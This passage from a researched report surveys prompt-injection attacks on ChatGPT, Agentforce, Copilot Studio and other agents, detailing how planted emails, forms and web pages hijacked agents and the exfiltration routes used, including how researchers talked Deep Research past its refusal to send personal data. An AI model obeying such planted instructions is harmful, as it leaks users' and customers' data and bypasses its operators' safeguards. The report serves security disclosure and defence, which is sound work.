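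In an article, Zenity gives the image leak as an example of a technique that resurfaces across platforms. Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in June 2023, and Zenity still considered it relevant more than two years later.

The table lists the main data thefts that researchers demonstrated on these three vendors' agents over the following year. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that read customer records, draft messages and take actions.

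| Published | Attack | Product | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | Email | Web request from OpenAI's servers |
| September 2025 | ForcedLeak | Agentforce | Sales enquiry form | Address of an image |
| November 2025 | HackedGPT | ChatGPT | Web page or blog comment | Images behind Bing links |
| January 2026 | ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | Email or file | One prepared web address per character |
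| April 2026 | ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | SharePoint form | Email |
| April 2026 | PipeLeak | Agentforce | Sales enquiry form | Email |
| September 2026 | SalesBleed | Agentforce | Sales enquiry form | Domain name lookup |

### A leak from OpenAI's own servers

Sharbat's attack on ChatGPT needed the victim's browser to load an image, so OpenAI could stop it by checking image addresses. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a theft that didn't involve the victim's browser. Radware, a web security company, attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and connected accounts and then writes a report.

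In the demonstration, the victim has connected Gmail to Deep Research and asks it to research the day's emails. One is a genuine message from the personnel department containing an employee's name and address. Another, which appears to be about a restructuring, comes from the attacker. It contains hidden instructions for the agent to find the employee's details, add them to a web address and open that address, supposedly to look up the employee in a compliance system. Deep Research's browsing tool runs on OpenAI's computers, so the request goes straight from there to the attacker. Neither the victim nor an employer monitoring its own network traffic sees anything.

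OpenAI's check on images had restricted one way for data to leave. Radware found no comparable limit on which addresses the newer browsing tool could open, so data could leave through that tool instead.

At first the agent refused to send personal data, even when the email claimed that the user had asked for the transfer. The researchers then learned the name of its browsing tool by questioning it and reading the parts of its reasoning that it displayed. Telling the agent to use that tool worked some of the time. Telling it to treat failures as network problems and try again worked more often, but it sometimes opened the address without the stolen data. Finally, the researchers told the agent to encode the data in base64, claiming that this would keep the data secure. Radware thinks this worked because the software that handled the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

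Radware says the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The victim's request also made the attack easier, because it told the agent to check every source that might have information about a new employee process. OpenAI later described a very similar email, quite possibly the same one, that worked in half of its tests.

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that ShadowLeak needed no user interaction. According to Radware, however, the attack does not start until the user asks for the research, so it is zero-click in the same sense as the attack on Cursor.

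Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, then confirmed the repair on September 3. Radware announced the attack on September 18, calling it the first zero-click prompt injection to leak data directly from ChatGPT's servers. That claim is narrow enough to be plausible. Rehberger's 2023 attack also bypassed the victim's browser, but it did so through another company's plugin.

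### Spelling out a secret

The security company Tenable had meanwhile found another hole in the check on image addresses. The check always accepted bing.com, and Bing's search results link to sites through bing.com addresses that redirect to them. Tenable got some test sites listed in Bing, copied their redirect addresses and used them to load images from its own server.

The redirect addresses can't be altered, so Tenable couldn't add stolen text to the end of one as Sharbat had done with Azure. Instead, it had Bing list a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send the word "hello", ChatGPT displayed the links for H, E, L, L and O in that order, and Tenable could read the word from the sequence of visits to its server.

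OpenAI was slow to address the url_safe bypass. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) dates the report to December 10, 2024, and lists six requests for an update by March 4, 2025. The vulnerability was still open when Tenable published the advisory. OpenAI later improved the check, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*.

In November 2025 Tenable showed that the Bing trick could be used to steal a user's private information from ChatGPT running GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in the week of the Las Vegas talks. The change that stopped Sharbat's Azure trick around that time therefore either came after Tenable's test or didn't cover Bing.

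Tenable also bypassed a safeguard that separates ChatGPT from the web. When ChatGPT opens a page, a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, reads it without access to the user's memories or the conversation. An attacker can hijack SearchGPT with an instruction hidden in the page, but can't steal that data from it.

Tenable planted instructions in the comments under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed them and ended its summary with further instructions, meant for ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation, so when the user sent another message, ChatGPT treated the instructions as its own earlier output and followed them. The user didn't see these instructions because a display bug hid any text after the first word on the opening line of a code block.

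Einstein's defence had failed in nearly the same way. Splitting the work between two models helps only if, as in Brauchler's shopping example, the model that reads untrusted text can't pass free text to the other.

In another version, the user only had to ask a question. Tenable built a website about "LLM Ninjas", an obscure subject with very little competition in search results, and served the payload only to SearchGPT. Other visitors, including Bing's crawler, saw a harmless page. ChatGPT found the site when the user asked about LLM Ninjas. Getting a malicious site chosen for a common question would be much harder.

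### ZombieAgent

After such attacks, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from modifying web addresses, so it could open them only exactly as received. This should have ended the method used in ShadowLeak, which relied on adding data to an address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* gets around the rule much as Tenable had got around the fixed Bing links. The attacker's email contains a finished address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. ChatGPT finds the data and opens the address for each character in turn, so the name "Zvika Doe" takes nine requests.

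Radware also prepared separate addresses for each position in the text to preserve the order of the characters. With 26 letters and ten digits, a block of ten characters needs 360 addresses. The payload first converts the text to lower case, which doesn't matter for a name but would corrupt most API keys. An attacker who wanted keys could add another 26 addresses per position for the capitals. The method suits short secrets but would be very slow for copying a document.

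When ChatGPT has several addresses to choose from, its choice carries information, but OpenAI based its rule on the assumption that the data had to be inside the address.

ZombieAgent's name comes from a version that persists in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had added two restrictions, apparently in response to earlier memory attacks. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat. It also would not open an attacker's address that came from a stored memory. But it could still read its memories and then use a connector.

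The victim gives ChatGPT a file containing a payload that saves two rules to its memory. One makes ChatGPT read an email with a particular subject line before answering any message and follow the email's instructions. The other makes it remember any sensitive information the user shares. The memory contains no web addresses for OpenAI's restriction to block, because they are in the email, which ChatGPT reads through the Gmail connector. The attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email with the same subject. In a different demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

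Radware also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT sends addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which emails the same payload to each of them. These emails come from the attacker's server, not the victim's account, so the recipients' spam filters have a fair chance of stopping them.

Radware sent its report to OpenAI's bug bounty service on September 26, 2025. The service reproduced the attack four days later, but OpenAI didn't fix the flaw until December 16, 81 days after the report. Radware doesn't explain the repair. Under the crawler rule that OpenAI described in January, an attacker would have to publish the pages and wait for the crawler to record them, which is inconvenient but might still be possible.

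### A link that created an agent

In July 2026, Zenity described another attack on ChatGPT, called AgentForger, which made Workspace Agent Builder, ChatGPT's tool for creating agents, create a malicious one. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victim had to follow a phishing link, so it was a one-click attack.

AgentForger requires a click, so it is easier to avoid than ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent. But it gives the attacker more control over what the agent is for, because the attacker creates it. Most hijacks take over an agent that somebody else has set up, with whatever instructions and tools it already has.

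Tenable had already reported in April 2025 that a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt, which the site submitted as soon as the page opened. OpenAI responded by checking a label that browsers attach to a request to show whether it came from another website.

### Approval for changes in Salesforce

After the disputed repair of Einstein in July 2025, Salesforce was more open about its next step. A notice in its *Security Advisories* dated August 14, the same day as Sharbat's article on the attack, announced that an employee would have to confirm two actions before they ran. One was Update Customer Contact, which Zenity had used to overwrite the email addresses.

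The notice calls the change "proactive" and doesn't mention Zenity. It also doesn't show whether the attack still worked between July 11 and August 14, but it is better evidence of a lasting repair than the July claim, because the confirmation doesn't depend on how the planted cases are worded.

On August 25 Salesforce extended the requirement to eight more actions, including resetting passwords, cancelling orders and creating cases. It said it was applying the requirement to all of Agentforce's standard actions. Companies had to make the same change themselves for any action they had built.

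### A list of trusted addresses

Requiring confirmation before an agent changes a record doesn't stop it from reading records or displaying images. Noma Security used both actions in ForcedLeak, an attack it reported to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. The payload arrived through Web-to-Lead, the public form for sales enquiries, and took effect when an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry. It consisted of a few simple questions, including one about mixing colours, and ended by asking for the email addresses of the company's sales leads and an image whose URL contained them.

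Salesforce had a browser rule that allowed images only from listed domains. Willison explains that one of these domains had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. In EchoLeak and Sharbat's attack, the attackers instead found a way to use a trusted domain that belonged to Microsoft.

Salesforce corrected the list and then added a broader restriction. From September 8, Agentforce and Einstein could use only external addresses that the customer's administrator had approved. This was 42 days after Noma's report, based on the dates in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes the update as mandatory and notes that administrators had to add every domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service.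 In a notice quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called the list of approved addresses a control against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it was no longer relying on keeping every payload away from the model.

PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how the restriction works in Agentforce's chat window. Before an answer appears, Salesforce's software replaces every unapproved address with a placeholder, including addresses in the page's layout code, where an attacker might hide a background image. This prevents the browser from contacting those addresses and removes phishing links the user might otherwise click.

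PromptArmor, which assesses the risks of AI products for companies, warns administrators not to approve whole families of sites on which anyone can publish. Approving them would recreate the Azure problem. PromptArmor also notes that the restriction covers only what the agent displays, so a tool that sends data by itself needs a different defence.

### Email from a hijacked sales agent

PipeLeak, which Capsule Security published in April 2026, used such a tool. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the payload again arrives in a public form for sales leads. When an employee asks the agent to review the new lead, the agent fetches other leads' records and emails them to the attacker. Capsule showed that the attack could take many records at once. The list of trusted addresses made no difference because the agent didn't need to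 display an address.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. That is a good objection for an agent that works unattended, like Zenity's copy of McKinsey's agent, but it is weaker here because PipeLeak starts with a request from an employee, who could also have checked the recipient's address.

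Capsule's argument about default settings was stronger. Salesforce had said eight months earlier that it was adding confirmation to all its standard actions, but in Capsule's demonstration an agent could still email customer data to a stranger without anyone's approval. Many administrators never change default settings, so a safeguard that is off by default leaves their companies exposed.

### SalesBleed

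In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack on Agentforce. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it used the same public enquiry form as ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. The payload took effect when an agent routinely processed the enquiry. The agent then searched the database with Query Records, the tool that had brought Zenity's planted cases into Einstein's conversations a year earlier. Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes, but noted that the payload could have requested anything the tool could reach, which usually includes accounts and contacts.

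The data got past the list of trusted addresses through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's numerical address before contacting it. Whoever runs the name server for a domain can see lookups for names under that domain, so an attacker who runs one can receive stolen text as part of a name. The text arrives even if the browser never loads anything from the site.

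The attack could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). An employee would be more likely to trust such a message than a stranger's email because it comes from the company's own agent in the company's own chat.

Zenity reported SalesBleed in June, and Salesforce completed the repair on August 18. Poireault describes it as a fix to the software that removes untrusted addresses. The repair blocked the route Zenity had found for getting data out, but companies still need the form that let the payload in. The researchers warn that any agent is at risk if it reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

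### A form instead of an email in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's 2025 repair of Copilot Studio stopped the emails that Zenity had sent to its customer service agent. Capsule's ShareLeak attack instead used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. The attacker entered the payload in an ordinary field, such as the one for comments. When the agent processed the form, Copilot Studio combined the payload with the agent's instructions, and the model treated it as part of them. The agent then collected customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers from SharePoint lists and emailed them to the attacker.

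The way out was the same as in Zenity's attack, an email tool that could write to anyone.

CSO Online reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms sometimes flagged ShareLeak's suspicious behaviour but the data still leaked, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on filters. The product probably detected the attack without blocking it. Claw Times treats the leak as a failure of Microsoft's patch, but CSO Online's account doesn't support this. It describes what Capsule found in its research, then says that Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule disclosed it.

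Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and listed it in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-21520. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) dates the entry to January 22 and gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The score is for an attacker with no account who needs no action from a user and can read confidential data but not change it. Claw Times reports that Capsule called the entry "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. Customers have nothing to install when a vendor repairs its own servers, so without such an entry they might never learn that their agents had been vulnerable.

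### Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak

Bargury had reported in August 2025 that an email could still make Microsoft 365 Copilot show its user a phishing link. Researchers later got Copilot to leak data again. SearchLeak, an attack by the data security company Varonis, required the victim to click a link, which passed a prompt to Copilot's search feature in the part of the address that normally holds a search term. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attack could expose emails, security codes and other sensitive content from the victim's mailbox, calendar and stored files. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical.

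On December 3, 2026, Cato Networks, which had demonstrated the Jira attack in June 2025, announced three zero-click ways to steal data from Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak that again use prompt injection in emails to steal data. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the three methods as similar to one another. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak had therefore not ended zero-click data theft from Copilot.

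### Error reports and browsers

In June 2026 the security company Tenet published an attack on several coding agents, including Cursor, that was equivalent to Zenity's attack through a Jira ticket. It used error reports from Sentry, a service that alerts developers when their software fails. Developers have good reason to show these reports to coding agents, since fixing errors is a large part of what these agents are used for. But an error report can contain text from whoever was using the software when it failed, just as a Jira ticket can contain a customer's email.

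Tenet reported a success rate of 85%, close to the highest rate in *Your AI, My Shell*. The developer still has to ask about the planted error, so the rate doesn't mean that an attacker could hijack 85% of developers who use such agents. The damage depends on what the agent can read and which actions it can take without approval.

Zenity returned to Black Hat in August 2026 with attacks on five AI browsers, which can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for their users. Attackers don't need to plant a ticket or share a document to target these browsers, because nearly every page they open contains text written by someone else. The browsers also work on sites where the user is already logged in, and they can send data out by opening another page.

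## How many organisations were exposed, and whether attackers have used the method (2025 to 2026)

In August 2025 Zenity also reported in *Pwn the Enterprise* that an outsider could find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, hundreds of mailboxes that open Jira tickets automatically, and hundreds of public forms that create Salesforce cases. SecurityWeek put the number of agents at over 3,000 and repeated the other two figures. A stranger could deliver a payload through any of these, but Zenity didn't say how many of the companies behind them an attacker could have stolen from.

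### How Zenity counted

Zenity found the Copilot Studio agents with its scanning tool, powerpwn. Zenity's *Agentic Recon* explains how such a scan works. Each Copilot Studio agent has a demonstration web page, and an outsider can look up or guess most of the page's address. One part identifies the company, another is a short code that makers rarely change, and the last comes from the agent's name. The scanner tries many combinations, and Microsoft's service responds differently depending on whether the agent doesn't exist, requires a login, or is open to anyone.

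Zenity used this method to find tens of thousands of agents. Elsewhere in the article it mentions "thousands of explorable public" agents, so the 3,500 were probably agents that would answer a stranger.

The number of reachable agents is probably higher than 3,500. The scan's guesses rely on default settings and common names, so it misses agents with unusual names. It would also class an agent as closed if its chat page required a login, even if the agent read a mailbox that anyone could write to, like the one in Zenity's own demonstration.

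The figure is probably too high as a count of vulnerable agents. Many companies want strangers to talk to their customer service agent, and one that only answers questions about opening hours has nothing to steal. Zenity concedes that finding a public agent is "not necessarily, by itself, evidence of a vulnerability". It did find some agents that disclosed too much, including one that held a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company, but it doesn't say how many.

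Microsoft's default settings help explain why so many agents were open. Copilot Studio agents used to be public unless the maker changed the setting. Microsoft began requiring a login by default after Zenity criticised the product at Black Hat in 2024. Makers can still turn the login off, and in February 2026 Microsoft reported that it repeatedly saw agents "exposed without authentication".

NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent rogue behavior and inline protection for Copilot Studio* cites Microsoft's figure of more than 230,000 organisations using Copilot Studio. If each of the 3,500 open agents the scan found belonged to a different organisation, about 1.5% of those organisations would have been exposed. The true share could be higher, because nobody knows how many open agents the scan missed.

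The researchers found the Jira mailboxes and Salesforce forms with search-engine queries for pages with telltale wording or addresses. *Pwn the Enterprise* doesn't list the queries or give exact totals. These two counts are even weaker evidence of danger than the Copilot Studio figure, because that scan at least found an agent. A public form shows that a stranger can put text into a company's records, but not whether anyone at the company uses Cursor or Einstein to read them, let alone with the settings that Zenity's attacks needed.

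### No success rates

Estimating the number of likely victims also requires knowing how many reachable agents had both valuable data and a way to send it out, and how often such agents would obey an attacker's instructions. If a tenth of the 3,500 agents had the data and the tools, and a payload worked on a tenth of those, an attacker could steal data from 35 agents. If both fractions were a half, the number would be 875.

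Zenity's written accounts of the attacks give neither fraction. The researchers ran the Copilot Studio attack on a replica that Zenity built, the Einstein attack on test records and part of the Cursor attack on dummy credentials. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks could work, since the products were real. But they don't show how often the attacks succeed, because a payload reworded until it worked once could produce the same video as one that worked every time.

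The replica may also have been easier to attack than a typical agent, since Zenity calls it misconfigured. It is not known how many of the 3,500 agents were set up the same way.

Researchers can measure success rates if they repeat an attack under fixed conditions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* does this for leading models in simulated office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. An attack counts as successful if it achieves a harmful result, such as stealing data. PromptArmor describes the benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The results cover models from 2026, so they can't supply the success rates missing from the August 2025 work, but a company could use them to compare models it might use now.

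### Planted text on public websites

In August 2025, Google responded to Zenity's research by telling SecurityWeek that prompt injection was "rarely seen in the wild" and was still largely a subject of academic work on hypothetical attacks. Google gave no figures and had a reason to play down a flaw in its own product. But its impression deserves some weight, because it runs one of the world's largest email services and employs teams that track criminal groups.

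In April 2026 Google published measurements from a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for phrases common in planted instructions, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to assess whether each passage looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

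Much of the rest was mischief or marketing. One site included instructions for AI assistants to change their tone, and several businesses included instructions to recommend them over their rivals. Another site lured assistants to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources.

A small number of pages contained prompts meant to steal data, and the example Google shows looks like a website owner's experiment. Others contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Google found few advanced attacks, such as those reusing data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Eight months after the Las Vegas talks, criminals had apparently made little use of such methods on public websites.

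Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the study's most quoted figure, but Google doesn't give the number of pages behind it. A rise from 100 to 132 would be much less worrying than one from 100,000 to 132,000. The figure also counts planted instructions, including amateurish ones, and doesn't show how many agents obeyed them.

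Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that block crawlers, so Google's search left out most social media. The initial search for common phrases could also have missed a payload like Aim's for EchoLeak, which did not mention AI. A site can also show its payload only to AI agents, as Tenable's did, and the archive would then contain only the harmless version.

A bigger limitation for workplace agents is that the study can't show whether companies were receiving payloads like those from August 2025. Those payloads arrived through private channels such as email and support tickets, which web archives don't contain.

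Security companies have found more determined attempts on the web. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text was meant to convince an AI ad checker that the ad had already passed review. Unit 42 reported the page in December 2025 as the first real example it knew of. It also found malicious sites that tried to trigger payments or extract sensitive information.

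Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the method, which fairly describes what they are trying to do. But Unit 42 graded the severity of each attack by what the attacker wanted, and it knew of no confirmed case of this kind of text fooling an advertisement checker in actual use.

Other companies reported similar findings. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten payloads that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 another company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. An agent that can spend money is an attractive target because the attacker doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen data.

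### Tools for sale

The closest match to the August 2025 attacks comes from criminal forums. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security vendor Proofpoint, describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

The calendar tool disguises its payload as a meeting agenda. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar before they accept it, as in the attacks on Gemini. If an AI assistant summarises the meeting, the payload contains instructions for it to upload data to the attacker and then delete those instructions. The email tool hides its payload in white text on a white background, as Sharbat did for ChatGPT.

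Another tool produced a PDF that looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. Proofpoint ran it through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. The file contained no malicious code for them to detect, only a one-sentence instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address. But the seller had put that instruction in a part of the file that an AI agent might never read, so the tool may not have worked.

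An advertisement shows that a seller expects to find customers, not that the product works or that anyone has used it successfully. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale, and it noted that most reports of the technique still came from researchers. It speculated that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

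Google Cloud told companies to expect "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems" in 2026. By the middle of that year, there was good evidence of preparation for such attacks but much less evidence of the attacks themselves.

### Attacks on developers' AI tools

By then, criminals had attacked AI systems in other ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws partly on Google's investigations of breaches at other companies. It reports that attackers had found no breakthrough way past the core protections of leading models and relied instead on supply-chain attacks, hiding malicious code in software that other people install.

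Some attackers distributed fake add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. A criminal group that Google calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, compromised LiteLLM, a widely used package that connects programs to AI models. The group used malware to steal cloud keys and other credentials, which its partners used for ransomware and extortion. Simakov had used a Jira ticket to make Cursor collect the same sort of credentials, but UNC6780 used ordinary malware and didn't need to manipulate a model.

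By September 2026 the group was also using prompt injection. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, the group tried to influence how AI coding assistants and AI-based security scanners assessed its malicious code. This is firmer evidence of malicious use than a web page or a forum advertisement, because it comes from a large campaign by a known criminal group. But the planted text was meant to get malware past inspection, not to make the agent itself carry out the theft or damage, as in Zenity's attacks.

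Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that malware called Dustmaker placed files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, where they blended in with the other files on a developer's computer. UNC6780 also collected logins for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. Google expects others to imitate the group, partly because its malware is now open source.

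### Breaches in which the attackers used AI

Two incidents reported in the same month are easy to confuse with agent hijacking. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes an AI agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Spain's data protection agency is investigating. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a team of agents there, which took thousands of credentials in under six hours.

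In both cases the attacker controlled the agents from the start. The incidents show that AI makes some criminals faster, but not whether a planted email can hijack a company's own assistant.

### Whether companies have lost data

None of these reports describes a company that lost data because planted text hijacked its workplace agent. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reached a similar view in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written some time after Google's April study. McKerchar calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations, and says no large company has yet had a high-profile disaster. Sophos would benefit from more alarm about AI agents, so this assessment is more credible.

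Microsoft used stronger language in February 2026, when it wrote that attackers were "equally fast at exploiting misconfigured AI workflows" as companies were at adopting Copilot Studio agents. This was a general warning, without details of a particular theft. Microsoft had earlier said that the EchoLeak flaw affected none of its customers.

Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because a hijacked agent's actions are hard to distinguish from its normal work. Zenity adds that many platforms still make it hard for administrators to see what their agents are doing. A company that discovered such a theft might also not disclose it, or might blame a stolen password.

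Large-scale thefts are less likely to have stayed hidden. Criminals usually make money from stolen data by selling it or threatening to publish it, and investigators would probably have traced at least a few of those cases back to an AI agent. But a spy who took a few documents from one company would have no reason to reveal the theft, and the company might never find out.
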